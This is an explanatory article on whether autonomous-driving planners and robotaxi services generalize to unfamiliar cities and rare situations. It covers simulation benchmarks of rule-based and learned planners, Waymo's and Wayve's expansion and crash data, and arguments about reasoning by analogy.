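Huang and colleagues tried to improve the driving without retraining the models. Their system adds programmed skills, such as passing an obstacle or choosing when to merge, and a vision-language model proposes when to use them. AI coding agents helped the team program and revise the system. The learned model can keep steering while a skill controls the speed. Before the team adjusted anything for Fail2Drive, the system raised SimLingo's success rate over all 200 routes from 67.2% to 80.0%, and AutoMoT's from 64.0% to 82.0%. SimLingo also gained a perception module with lidar, so its improvement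 can't be attributed to the skills alone.

The coding agents then revised the skills using records of drives on 68 of Fail2Drive's routes, and the success rates rose to 92.0% for SimLingo and 89.0% for AutoMoT. The revisions also worked on the 132 routes that the team had set aside, where AutoMoT succeeded 94.7% of the time with the revised skills, compared with 68.9% on its own. But those routes probably contained the same kinds of scenario, such as blocked roads and strange obstacles, that were in the records the coding agents had used. The earlier figures of 80% and 82% are therefore a better guide to how the skills handle scenes that nobody had prepared them for.

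## Rule-based and learned planners in cities they were not built for

Fail2Drive's rule-based driver performed almost as well on the altered routes as on the originals, but its developers had extended its rules for the altered routes beforehand. A fairer test moves a rule-based planner to a new place without changing its rules. In 2026, researchers at Mercedes-Benz and two German universities ran such a test on PDM-Closed, which had outscored competing learned planners three years earlier. They also tested four learned planners in the same new cities.

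### Fifteen paths and a formula for speed

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built PDM-Closed for nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving in the United States and Singapore. Each simulation starts from a real recording and lasts 15 seconds. The planner receives a detailed map and the true positions and speeds of other road users. It then works in five steps:

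1. Search the map for lanes that lead along the route, and take their centreline.
2. Assume that all other road users will keep their present speed and direction.
3. Generate 15 possible paths by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three positions: on the centreline, or a metre to either side.
4. Simulate how the car would follow each path over the next four seconds.
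5. Score the simulated drives for traffic rules, progress and comfort, and choose the best. If even that one leads to a collision within two seconds, make an emergency stop.

The speed along each path comes from the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000), used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It gives the car's acceleration as

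dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

where v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed and s the gap to the vehicle ahead. The desired gap s* is

s* = s₀ + vT + v × Δv / (2√(ab))

Here Δv is how much faster the car is than the vehicle ahead. Engineers choose the other values: the maximum acceleration a, a comfortable braking rate b, the gap s₀ at a standstill, and the time gap T that the car should keep behind the vehicle ahead.

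Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres a second with a target speed of 15, and the vehicle ahead is 30 metres away. Let a be 1 and b be 2 metres per second squared, s₀ 2 metres and T 1.5 seconds. If both vehicles are moving at the same speed, s* is 2 + 15 = 17 metres, and

dv/dt = 1 − (10/15)⁴ − (17/30)² = 1 − 0.20 − 0.32 = 0.48

so the car speeds up gently. If the vehicle ahead is a parked van, Δv is 10 and s* grows to 17 + 100/2.83 = 52.4 metres. The result is then 1 − 0.20 − 3.05, or about −2.2, and the car brakes.

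Once the car has stopped two metres behind the van, the formula gives 1 − 0 − (2/2)² = 0. The car will stay there as long as the van does, because the formula has no term for steering. PDM-Closed can move a metre sideways, which is enough to pass a car parked partly in the lane but not one that blocks it.

### First place in 2023, 42 points in 2024

nuPlan's driving score runs from 0 to 100 and averages progress, comfort, compliance with the speed limit and the time left before a possible collision. It drops to zero for the worst failures, such as causing a collision or barely moving. On a standard set of 1,118 ordinary scenarios called Val14, PDM-Closed scored 93 with recorded traffic. The best learned planner in Dauner's comparison scored 73, less than the 76 that the Intelligent Driver Model achieved by itself.

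A version called PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams (*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia*, 2024). It included a neural network because the contest also graded how well a planner predicted the human driver's path. But the network changed only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, which the simulator's controller didn't use, so only the rules affected how the car drove.

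Dauner and colleagues warned that their planner couldn't change lanes and that they hadn't tested it in unfamiliar towns or new kinds of situation. A year later, *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues, 2024) tested planners in rare situations. Its benchmark, interPlan, has 80 scenarios made by adding obstacles, jaywalkers or new destinations to nuPlan recordings. None of the planners had trained on these scenarios.

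| Situation | PDM-Closed | Intelligent Driver Model alone | Best learned planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parked car partly in the lane | 74 | 0 | 36 |
| Lane change needed | 62 | 61 | 37 |
| Jaywalkers | 48 | 66 | 56 |
| Construction zone | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Parked car blocking the lane | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Accident site | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| All 80 scenarios | 42 | 31 | 25 |

PDM-Closed still had the highest overall score, but more than half of its 42 points came from lane-change scenarios in which it never changed lanes. It got those points for driving safely and comfortably in the wrong lane. It handled jaywalkers worse than the simpler formula it was built on, and in one scenario it swerved past them at high speed instead of waiting.

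The learned planners failed differently. Some drove off the road or hit other cars while changing lanes, and one often stopped and got stuck.

The obvious remedy for many of PDM-Closed's failures was to give it more manoeuvres. Hallgarten and colleagues had a language model choose between staying in the lane, merging, overtaking and waiting, and PDM-Closed then carried out the choice. The score rose to 53 with the best of three language models and fell to 40 with the worst.

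Little of this showed up in the ordinary nuPlan scenarios. Hallgarten's team examined the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 28 of them, the simulation was at fault, for example because it started the car off the road or had other cars run a red light. None required a lane change in traffic. Researchers still use interPlan's tools to fill this gap, and *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) describes a newer set of 80 rare scenarios made with them.

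### Four German cities and San Francisco

Every interPlan scenario takes place on nuPlan's own roads. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests planners on new roads, using drone recordings of traffic converted into nuPlan's format. Its 1,182 scenarios come from Sindelfingen (490), Stuttgart (206), Munich (205), San Francisco (180) and Berlin (101). In each one, the planner replaces a car that a person drove. Pedestrians and cyclists are much more common than in the standard nuPlan scenarios, and some scenarios take place in parking lots and pedestrian areas.

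The learned planners had trained only on nuPlan's recordings from the United States and Singapore. PlanTF, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner learned by imitation, and PLUTO also uses rules to refine its output. CaRL (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) learned by reinforcement, with a reward based on the share of the route it completed. Offences such as speeding reduced the reward, and a collision ended the run.

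The table gives the scores with recorded traffic, which doesn't react to the planner's car.

| Planner | Method | Familiar cities | New cities | Relative fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.84 | 48.07 | 48% |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.27 | 34.00 | 60% |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 92.88 | 36.74 | 60% |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.87 | 37.49 | 58% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement | 93.87 | 72.57 | 23% |
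| Replay of the human's drive | | 96.39 | 90.71 | 6% |

Four of the five planners scored within about four points of each other in the familiar cities, but the same four were spread across about 36 points in the new ones. The scores from the familiar cities alone gave no reason to prefer CaRL to PLUTO.

A change of country is not the main cause of the fall. Diffusion Planner scored 36.80 in San Francisco, below its 49.16 in Sindelfingen, although nuPlan's recordings include US driving. PDM-Closed scored 77.77 in San Francisco, much higher than in any of the German cities. The new scenarios differ from the old ones in road layout, crowding and local habits at once, and Canevaro and colleagues leave separating these causes to later work.

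The conversion from drone recordings may also have contributed to the fall. The human replay scored 90.71, so the converted roads and traffic are evidently drivable, but a neural network can react to small differences in how a map or a vehicle's movement is recorded. Converting drone recordings from one of nuPlan's own cities in the same way would show how much of the fall this explains.

### Standing still and driving into people

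A planner that stops for no reason and one that hits a pedestrian can both score zero. Separate measures for the new cities show how often each planner caused a collision and how far it got compared with the human driver.

| Planner | Scenarios without a collision it caused | Progress compared with the human | Scenarios with at least 20% of the human's progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDM-Closed | 89.25% | 50% | 67% |
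| PlanTF | 86.04% | 36% | 52% |
| PLUTO | 88.98% | 39% | 53% |
| Diffusion Planner | 78.93% | 49% | 63% |
| CaRL | 89.25% | 83% | 91% |

PDM-Closed scored zero for lack of progress in a third of the scenarios, about three times as often as it caused a collision. This is probably partly because it assumes that everyone keeps walking in a straight line. A pedestrian walks five to six metres in four seconds, so on a crowded street many people seem about to cross the car's path. The planner then predicts a collision for most of the 15 combinations of speed and position it considers. Its rules also prevent it from using the opposite lane to pass a parked vehicle, which CaRL did in one of Canevaro and colleagues' examples.

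CaRL matched PDM-Closed's collision rate while getting much further. If progress stands for distance, it caused about 40% fewer collisions per metre. Even so, both planners caused a collision in more than one in ten 15-second drives. That would be disastrous on a real street, but the simulation probably exaggerates it. Recorded pedestrians don't react, so someone who walked behind the original car may walk into a simulated one that arrives a second later. (The human replay caused no collisions, but only because the team had removed any scenario in which it did.)

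Diffusion Planner showed both faults. It drove into pedestrians during a crowded right turn in one scenario and stood still on an empty road in another.

### When the other cars react

Canevaro and colleagues repeated the test with the other vehicles controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, which makes them brake for the planner's car. PLUTO's score in the new cities rose from 36.74 to 63.03. Its collision rate hardly changed, but its progress rose from 39% to 61% of the human driver's. The researchers suggest that the simulated cars leave larger gaps than the recorded human drivers did, which would help PLUTO's rule-based part.

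CaRL fell slightly, to 70.27, and PLUTO overtook it in Berlin and San Francisco. PDM-Closed gained less than two points.

Neither kind of traffic is realistic. Recorded drivers don't brake to avoid a collision, and simulated drivers follow their lanes more passively than people do. PLUTO's true ability in these cities could therefore lie between its two scores or outside them, but PDM-Closed scores low with either kind of traffic.

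### Small errors that accumulate

A planner trained to imitate people can also fail on familiar streets if the car doesn't do exactly what the planner commands, because the training recordings rarely show how to get back on course. At 10 metres a second, a car pointing one degree off course drifts 17 centimetres sideways every second.

Suppose a planner makes T decisions during a drive and gets each one wrong with probability ε in scenes like those in the recordings. If a mistake doesn't affect later decisions, the expected number of mistakes is Tε. But a mistake may take the car into an unfamiliar scene, where the next decision is more likely to be wrong. In the worst case, every decision after the first mistake is wrong, and the expected number of mistakes is about T²ε/2.

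With 150 decisions and an error probability of 0.1%, the first formula gives 0.15 mistakes per drive and the second about 11. About one drive in seven would go wrong and never recover, and the rest would contain no mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives T²ε as the general upper limit.

Their remedy, DAgger, is to let the trained model drive, ask an expert for the right action in each scene it reaches, and retrain the model on the old and new examples together. If the expert can recover quickly from the model's mistakes, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to T instead of T². Zhong and colleagues used a variant to retrain SimLingo, with a rule-based driver as the expert. Ordinary recordings don't allow this, because the recorded drivers can't be asked what they would do in the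 scenes the model reaches.

The second part of the *Shift & Drift* benchmark adds random errors to each planner's steering and acceleration commands. One kind, jitter, changes independently at every step. The other, drift, lasts for about half a second at a time, like a gust of wind. These are the scores in familiar cities with recorded traffic and the strongest errors:

| Planner | No errors | Jitter | Drift |
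| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PDM-Closed | 92.84 | 76.46 | 70.45 |
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 51.97 | 42.69 |
| PLUTO | 92.88 | 67.87 | 63.39 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 63.40 | 52.90 |
| CaRL | 93.87 | 88.40 | 87.08 |

Drift was more harmful than jitter, even though the typical drift error at any moment is about half as large by the benchmark's formulas. Jitters to the left and right soon cancel out, while drift pushes the car the same way for several steps. In one example, a car driven by Diffusion Planner slid away from the middle of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic.

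The imitation planners had been trained on data that included artificially disturbed positions, but this evidently didn't prepare them well enough for this problem. CaRL had dealt with the results of its own actions, many of them random, throughout its training. PDM-Closed came second, probably because it goes back to the lane's centreline for every new plan. However, its internal simulations assume that the car follows commands perfectly, so it can choose a path with too little room for error.

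The effects of the errors and of a new city seem to overlap in Canevaro and colleagues' results, although the researchers write that the errors compound the difficulty. Strong drift lowered Diffusion Planner's score by 41% in familiar cities but by only 20% in the new ones, and the other planners show the same pattern. A scenario that already scores zero can't score lower, and a car that hardly moves has little chance to drift off course.

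### How far CaRL's lead can be trusted

CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed depends heavily on Sindelfingen, which supplied 41% of the scenarios. CaRL scored 73.51 there and PDM-Closed 27.22. In Munich, the two were almost equal, at 57.59 and 57.02. Across the four cities other than Sindelfingen, CaRL averaged about 72 and PDM-Closed about 63, a lead of about nine points compared with 24.5 overall. The imitation planners remain further behind, scoring between 29 and 55.

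The scoring also differed between the familiar and the new cities. With nuPlan's usual thresholds, the human replay would have scored only about 65 in the new scenarios, because people on crowded streets pass each other closely and use the opposite lane. The team therefore loosened several limits, such as letting a car come within half a second of a collision instead of one second, and leave the drivable area by three metres instead of 30 centimetres.

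The planners' scores fell this far even with the looser limits, and they would have fallen further with the old ones. The ranking might also have been different. CaRL broke the rule on driving direction more often than PDM-Closed did, even with the looser limits. But PDM-Closed chooses paths with a scoring function modelled on nuPlan's, and if that function kept the old limits, it was rejecting paths that the benchmark would have accepted. Scoring every planner under both sets of limits would show how much the change affected the scores and the ranking.

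CaRL's reward also resembles nuPlan's score, since both favour progress and penalise collisions, whereas imitation planners learn to match human drivers. But this resemblance can't explain CaRL's whole lead, because PDM-Closed chooses its paths by much the same standard and did far worse. Unlike PDM-Closed, CaRL isn't limited to 15 paths. It sets the steering and acceleration directly, while most nuPlan planners draw a path and leave a separate controller to follow it. Direct control could also have helped in the tests with steering errors, whatever the training method.

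Those tests therefore can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of one planner's other features. GIGAFLOW, another planner trained by reinforcement, scored 93.8 on Val14 with reactive traffic, according to Jaeger and colleagues, but Canevaro's team didn't include it. Training the same network once by imitation and once by reinforcement, then testing both versions in Munich, would be more informative than adding a sixth planner. Retraining the imitation planners on some German recordings would also help, since nobody has measured how much of their lost performance a few local examples would recover.

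All five planners were also given everyone's exact position. In a real car, a planner would have to work with the detector's mistakes, which can be severe in a new country. The drone recordings even include people hidden from a car's own sensors by parked vehicles. In a scenario made from such a recording, the planner would have been given the position of the girl in Santa Monica while she was still behind the SUV.

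## Taking a driving system to a new city: Waymo and Wayve

Unlike the planners in those simulations, Waymo's cars have to detect other road users with their own sensors. By October 2026 they were operating without a driver in 15 American metropolitan areas, which is the strongest evidence so far that a driving system can move to new places. Wayve, a British company, is trying to do the same with an end-to-end model and without detailed maps.

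### From the first map to paying passengers

In January 2026, Waymo served six areas: Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami (Eastern Eye, *Waymo fleet trains on London's unique streets ahead of driverless taxi rollout*). It added Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in February, for a total of 10 (CBS News, *Waymo's driverless taxis are now available in Dallas*, 2026). Waymo then added Nashville, and reached 14 in September with Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). By late October, it was also carrying riders in a 24-square-mile area of Las Vegas and had announced plans for Toronto and Madrid.

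The company goes through much the same steps each time:

1. Map the streets. The cars use the map to keep track of where they are, according to Wessling (2025), in *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit*.
2. Drive the cars manually, then let the software drive with a person behind the wheel.
3. Compare the software's driving with a "proven baseline" and look for local differences.
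4. Adjust the software where those differences matter, and check the result on the road and in simulation.
5. Carry employees without a driver, then some members of the public, then everyone.

The third and fourth steps come from Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025). In San Diego, the whole process took a little over 11 months. Waymo started driving there on November 3, 2025, and announced in July 2026 that employees would soon ride without a driver (Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is starting robotaxi service in San Diego* (2026)). It opened the service to everyone on October 14, 2026.

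Waymo says the local differences it has to adjust for "are becoming fewer with every city," but it doesn't list them. Its product chief, Saswat Panigrahi, told Fast Company (2025) that the work in Los Angeles went faster because the software had already dealt with fast roads in Phoenix and narrow ones in San Francisco. He said the work went faster again in Austin, and then again in Atlanta.

That is what we'd expect if the software generalizes, but we'd also expect it from a company that has practised the routine many times and has more money to spend on it. Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*. The time from first drive to launch depends on the software, the staff and the budget.

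### How a map helps

A detailed map records features such as lane edges, the positions of traffic lights and which lane turns where. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that such maps reduce the burden on perception. At a complicated junction with five traffic lights, a car with a map only has to detect the colour of the light for its lane, whereas without one it would first have to work out from its sensors which light that is.

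A map therefore turns part of the environmental shift into data that people can check before the first passenger gets in. This works for permanent features, but much less well for a street that changes on Saturdays. Soon after the Denver launch, a Waymo drove past barricades and into a farmers market, though nobody was hurt, according to KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026). The car's map presumably showed an ordinary street there.

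A map can also be wrong, as Cruise's was about the edge of a lane in San Francisco, and someone has to keep it up to date. It limits the service to the area the company has surveyed. KUNC's reporter lived outside Waymo's 60 square miles of Denver and walked 20 minutes to get a ride.

### Snow and left-hand traffic

Most of the 15 areas are warm, so moving between them shows little about how the cars handle winter. Waymo said in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its cars already coped with rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but that it was still working on snow. It had tested for years in California's Sierra Nevada and Michigan's Upper Peninsula.

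In March 2026, Waymo released footage of its cars on snowy streets in six places, including New York, Denver and Detroit. Hunt (2026), in *Waymo is tweaking its self-driving car tech to navigate in heavy snowfall*, reports that after that winter the company was adjusting how it charges the cars in the cold, where they drop people off when a snowbank is in the way, and how it plans for each city's ploughing and road closures. None of these adjustments concerns the driving itself. Waymo may have had little to fix there, or may have chosen not to discuss it.

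Waymo's test cars in Denver had people in the driver's seat, and the winter there was warm and dry, according to Fish (2026), in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*. The driverless service opened in September with a new vehicle, the Ojai, which can clean snow and ice off its sensors. Footage that a company selects can show that a car can drive in snow, but not how often it fails. Scott Moura, a Berkeley professor, answered "We'll see" when KUNC asked him whether the cars would be safer than people in Denver's bad weather.

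Moving to London brings a different kind of change, called concept shift. Traffic keeps left, so the same view of two empty lanes now calls for the opposite choice. Engineers can put the correct side of the road into a map or a rule, but a prediction model trained only on American recordings needs new examples. Mirroring those recordings would supply some, although every sign in them would read backwards and none would contain a zebra crossing. Flashing yellow globes on poles mark these crossings, where drivers and pedestrians typically settle who goes first by eye contact.

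Waymo had 24 cars in London by January 2026, and people had been driving them manually for two months. The software took over the driving in April, and Waymo's co-founder said the core AI was "generalizing very well", but the company gave no figures (Semafor's *Waymo pilots autonomous cars in London*). *London is the big test for driverless cars* (Wolmar, 2026) reports that self-driving cars on London's streets still had safety drivers in October. Wolmar, a transport writer and long-time sceptic, overtook one that was stuck in a one-lane street because its software couldn't determine whether a parking car was in its way. He doesn't say which company's car it was. London has therefore produced no evidence yet of successful driverless transfer, and little evidence of failure.

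### Injuries over 271 million miles

The latest crash comparison is Waymo's own and covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
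| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts and intervals here are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals treat the human rate as exact, so the real uncertainty is larger. For instance, Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police, which a national estimate puts at 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

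The reduction differs a lot by type of crash. These are the main types in which someone was injured:

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
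| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and in most of them the Waymo was probably the car in front. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund, found a similar pattern. Its study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

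Their preprint is the best outside check on the overall result. The three researchers read the crash reports that companies had to file with the federal government from July 2021 to December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each crash. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. The judgement is subjective, and the mileage figures still come from Waymo, since no federal rule requires companies to report them. Waymo drove most of the 271 million miles, and entered most of the new cities, after the study period.

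Waymo's cars crash less in both comparisons, but the two differ on where the advantage is greatest. The institute's figures by city come from Streetsblog NYC (2026).

| City | Waymo: fewer injury crashes | IIHS: fewer crashes worth reporting to police |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 71% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 90% | 35% |

San Francisco comes first on one list and last on the other. The two studies count different crashes over different years, but the choice of human drivers for comparison probably matters too. Teoh and colleagues used crash rates for the whole urban area, while Waymo weighted its rate toward the busy streets its cars use. The first method makes a car that drives mostly downtown look worse. Neither list is good evidence that the software suits one city better than another.

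Waymo's own crash rates are more useful for that purpose, because they don't depend on the human benchmark. The cars had 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix, where the public service began in 2020, 0.52 in Austin, 0.67 in San Francisco, 0.81 in Atlanta and 0.86 in Los Angeles. The human rates range from 1.95 to 6.71, so even if the cars got worse by moving, their rate stayed far below the human rate in every city. The cars haven't yet driven enough miles in the newer cities to compare serious-injury crashes. They had none in Atlanta, but average human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and about 15% of the time would have had none by chance.

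Unlike these counts, insurance data indicate who was to blame. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo found 88% fewer liability claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries over 25.3 million miles than for human drivers. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault involved a wheel that came off.

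### How a good average can hide a bad day

Those low crash rates cover the same period in which Waymo's cars passed school buses and entered floodwater. A car can perform badly in rare conditions without much effect on its overall crash rate. Suppose one mile in 100,000 is on a flooded road, and a car there has an injury crash once every 1,000 miles, about 1,500 times its usual rate. Over 271 million miles, this would add about three injury crashes to the 183, and the overall reduction would still be 82%.

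The count excludes many failures, such as blocking a fire engine or passing a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo had driven too few miles, and includes little or no driving in snow.

Pausing the service in storms also lowers Waymo's crash rate without improving its driving, since the human figures include people who drove through storms. But these pauses can't explain most of an 82% reduction in cities where the weather is usually dry.

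Rare conditions also occur in familiar cities. Waymo has carried passengers without a driver in San Francisco since 2022, but according to Hindustan Times, several of its cars there got stuck in traffic on the Fourth of July in 2026 until their batteries ran out, and another drove toward the fireworks. An ordinary day in Atlanta probably resembles the training data more than that night did. Counting the cities Waymo serves therefore overstates how many kinds of environment its cars have mastered.

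### Wayve and the car without a detailed map

Wayve's end-to-end model still needs directions, such as "second exit at the roundabout," but it does not need a survey of every lane. So in principle, the car can drive down a street that nobody at the company has visited.

The model then has to work out while driving whatever the map would have shown. If a truck hides the arrow painted on the road, the model has to infer from other traffic which lane is for turning. If it gets a local custom wrong, the usual fix is to retrain it.

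A model trained in one country can also learn shortcuts. In British recordings, every competent driver keeps left. A model could learn to keep to the side used by the traffic in front, or to always keep left, and it would score the same in any British test. Only a test in a country that drives on the right would show which rule a model had learned, much as the construction site without cones did in Fail2Drive.

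On September 3, 2026, Uber and Wayve launched the first self-driving taxis that Londoners could hail (BNN Bloomberg, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). The cars are electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es with a person behind the wheel (Lewis, *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London*, 2026). London is hard to drive in, but it is also Wayve's home city, so success there would be little evidence that its system can handle a new city. London is a foreign city for Waymo, and any comparison of the two companies there should allow for that difference.

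Wayve's driving abroad is a better test. To judge it, we'd want to know how often the safety driver had to step in before the model had any local data, how many hours of local driving the company then added, and how often the driver stepped in afterwards. A sharp improvement from a little data would be plausible, since ten labelled scenes recovered most of a lidar detector's lost accuracy in Wang and colleagues' experiments. But the company usually picks the routes and decides what counts as stepping in. Unless an outsider checks those choices, the numbers can't be compared with Waymo's crash record.

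Both companies have to adapt their systems to a new city, but they do it differently. Waymo makes a new map for each city, adjusts the learned software when it finds a reason to, and has to add local traffic law to the layer that checks each path. Wayve doesn't use such a map, so more of the adaptation has to come from training data. A map is easier to inspect than the recordings used for training, but recordings are easier to collect in large numbers, particularly if ordinary cars with cameras can make them.

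### Telling generalization from preparation

Waymo's record shows that its whole process transfers to new cities, but not how much the software could do without that process, because the public figures cover only the driving done after the mapping, adjustments and supervised driving have finished. Waymo (2025) says that its system can drive itself in new cities around the United States, but the company hasn't published the first-week performance figures that would make this evidence of generalization. A good record in familiar cities can't replace those figures, because planners that performed almost equally well in familiar cities in simulation performed very differently in German ones.

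The test itself would be simple. Freeze one release of the software. Let it drive, with a person behind the wheel, on routes that an outsider has chosen, both at home and in a city it has never trained on, and count the mistakes that the person has to correct. Then add the map and repeat the drive in the new city. Then add the local training data and repeat it again. If the first run abroad is about as good as the one at home, the software generalizes. If only the last one is, the preparation did the work. (Waymo's cars may not run at all without a map. In that case the test would start at the second step, and the map would count as preparation.)

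Crashes are too rare to show before launch whether a system drives worse in a new city. Waymo's cars have an injury crash about once every 1.5 million miles. Corrections by a safety driver are much more common. If they happen once every 1,000 miles in the home city, about 23,000 miles in each city would usually be enough to detect a rate twice as high in the new one. Waymo's 24 London cars could cover that distance in ten days if each drove 100 miles a day.

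Ordinary streets would still leave out the farmers market and the flood, so someone has to stage those. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried an independent driving test in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, passed 6 of the 14 tests of driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average person. The test also revealed dangerous situations that were not previously known to be a problem for that software. Giving Waymo or Wayve the same test before and after the local work would measure how much the preparation improves driving in conditions that a few weeks of normal driving might never include.

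## Whether reasoning by analogy would help, and whether language models supply it

Before opening in a new city, a company can stage some of the situations its cars will meet, such as a flood or a farmers market, but not all of them. In a 2021 interview with Quanta Magazine, Melanie Mitchell argued that people handle unfamiliar situations by analogy and that self-driving cars will have to do the same. One step in her argument is weaker now because language models have improved a great deal since then.

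### Mitchell's argument in steps

1. Self-driving cars don't know what to do when a situation differs even slightly from their training.
2. People handle such a situation by relating it to something they have already experienced.
3. Early AI researchers wrote rules for behaviour, and later ones trained networks on huge numbers of examples. Neither method has produced this ability.
4. Self-driving cars therefore need a way to make analogies.

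Mitchell's example for the third step is the word "bridge." A network trained on millions of pictures of bridges can probably recognise a new one over a river, but it can't extend the concept to bridging the gender gap. She thinks training on thousands more examples misses the point, because abstraction is supposed to work from very few. In the slides for *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell calls forming concepts and making analogies the most important open problems in AI.

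The first step has good support in simulation, where removing the cones from a construction site made one planner fail every time. It has less support on real roads, since Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in several cities, at least after the company has prepared to operate there. The second step is hard to check, because a driver who stops at a fallen tree may be thinking of a parked truck or may just know that cars can't drive through solid objects. The conclusion also assumes that cars have no way of coping that people don't use.

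### Structure mapping, from a pedestrian to an emu

Structure mapping is a precise account of analogy. Ken Forbus and other AI researchers wrote programs that take descriptions of two situations in formal logic and match the sentences by their structure, regardless of which objects they mention. An electron in a description of an atom can therefore match a planet in a description of the solar system.

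Suppose a driving system can yield to a pedestrian and now meets an emu, which never appeared in its training data. A description of the familiar scene might be:

TOWARD(pedestrian, lane)

SAME-TIME(pedestrian, car)

CAUSE(TOWARD and SAME-TIME, YIELD(car, pedestrian))

The first line means that the pedestrian is moving toward the car's lane. The second means that the car and the pedestrian will reach the point where their paths cross at about the same time. The third means that these two facts are the reason to yield. For the new scene, the system has only the first two lines, with "emu" in place of "pedestrian." These match the first two lines of the old scene, so the system copies the third line, makes the same substitution, and gets YIELD(car, emu).

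Objects at different distances and speeds can take the same time to reach the crossing point. A car 30 metres away, moving at 10 metres a second, will get there in three seconds. So will a pedestrian 4.2 metres away, walking at 1.4 metres a second, and an emu 15 metres away, running at 5 metres a second.

| Relation in the familiar scene | Does it hold for the emu? |
| --- | --- |
| The pedestrian is moving toward the car's lane | Yes |
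| Pedestrian and car will reach the same point at the same time | Yes |
| A collision would hurt the pedestrian | Yes, and perhaps the passengers too |
| If the car brakes, the pedestrian will get across first | Probably, but an emu may turn back |
| The pedestrian has seen the car and may wait for it | No |
| The pedestrian is likely to cross at a crosswalk or signal | No |

The car should therefore yield to the emu but leave more room than it would for a person. The emu's two legs and upright neck are irrelevant to that decision. In Fail2Drive, though, two models were more likely to brake for animals with long, humanlike legs, which suggests that they were matching objects by appearance.

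Mitchell thinks the idea behind structure mapping is right, but says that these programs largely left out learning. People wrote the sentences the programs compared, and "revolves around" was only a symbol to the computer. A car would have to produce a description like TOWARD(emu, lane) itself. In Tempe, Uber's software located a woman for more than five seconds but kept erasing the evidence that she was walking toward the lane, so even a perfect analogy program on top of it would have had nothing to match.

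The emu is also an easy case. A rule to brake for anything about to enter the car's path covers it without analogy. PlanT 2.0, which received true object positions, lost only about 6% of its score when the objects it had to brake for looked different. If cars need analogy, they need it for scenes where such a simple rule gives the wrong answer.

### Marcus and the parade

In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that a learned model does well if the road resembles its training data, but that there is no way to list all the odd things that can happen. He repeats an example from a 2016 interview. A person who has rarely seen a parade can still reason that there are a lot of people around, so it's best to stop and wait, but a car that has only memorised individual pedestrians may be confused by the crowd.

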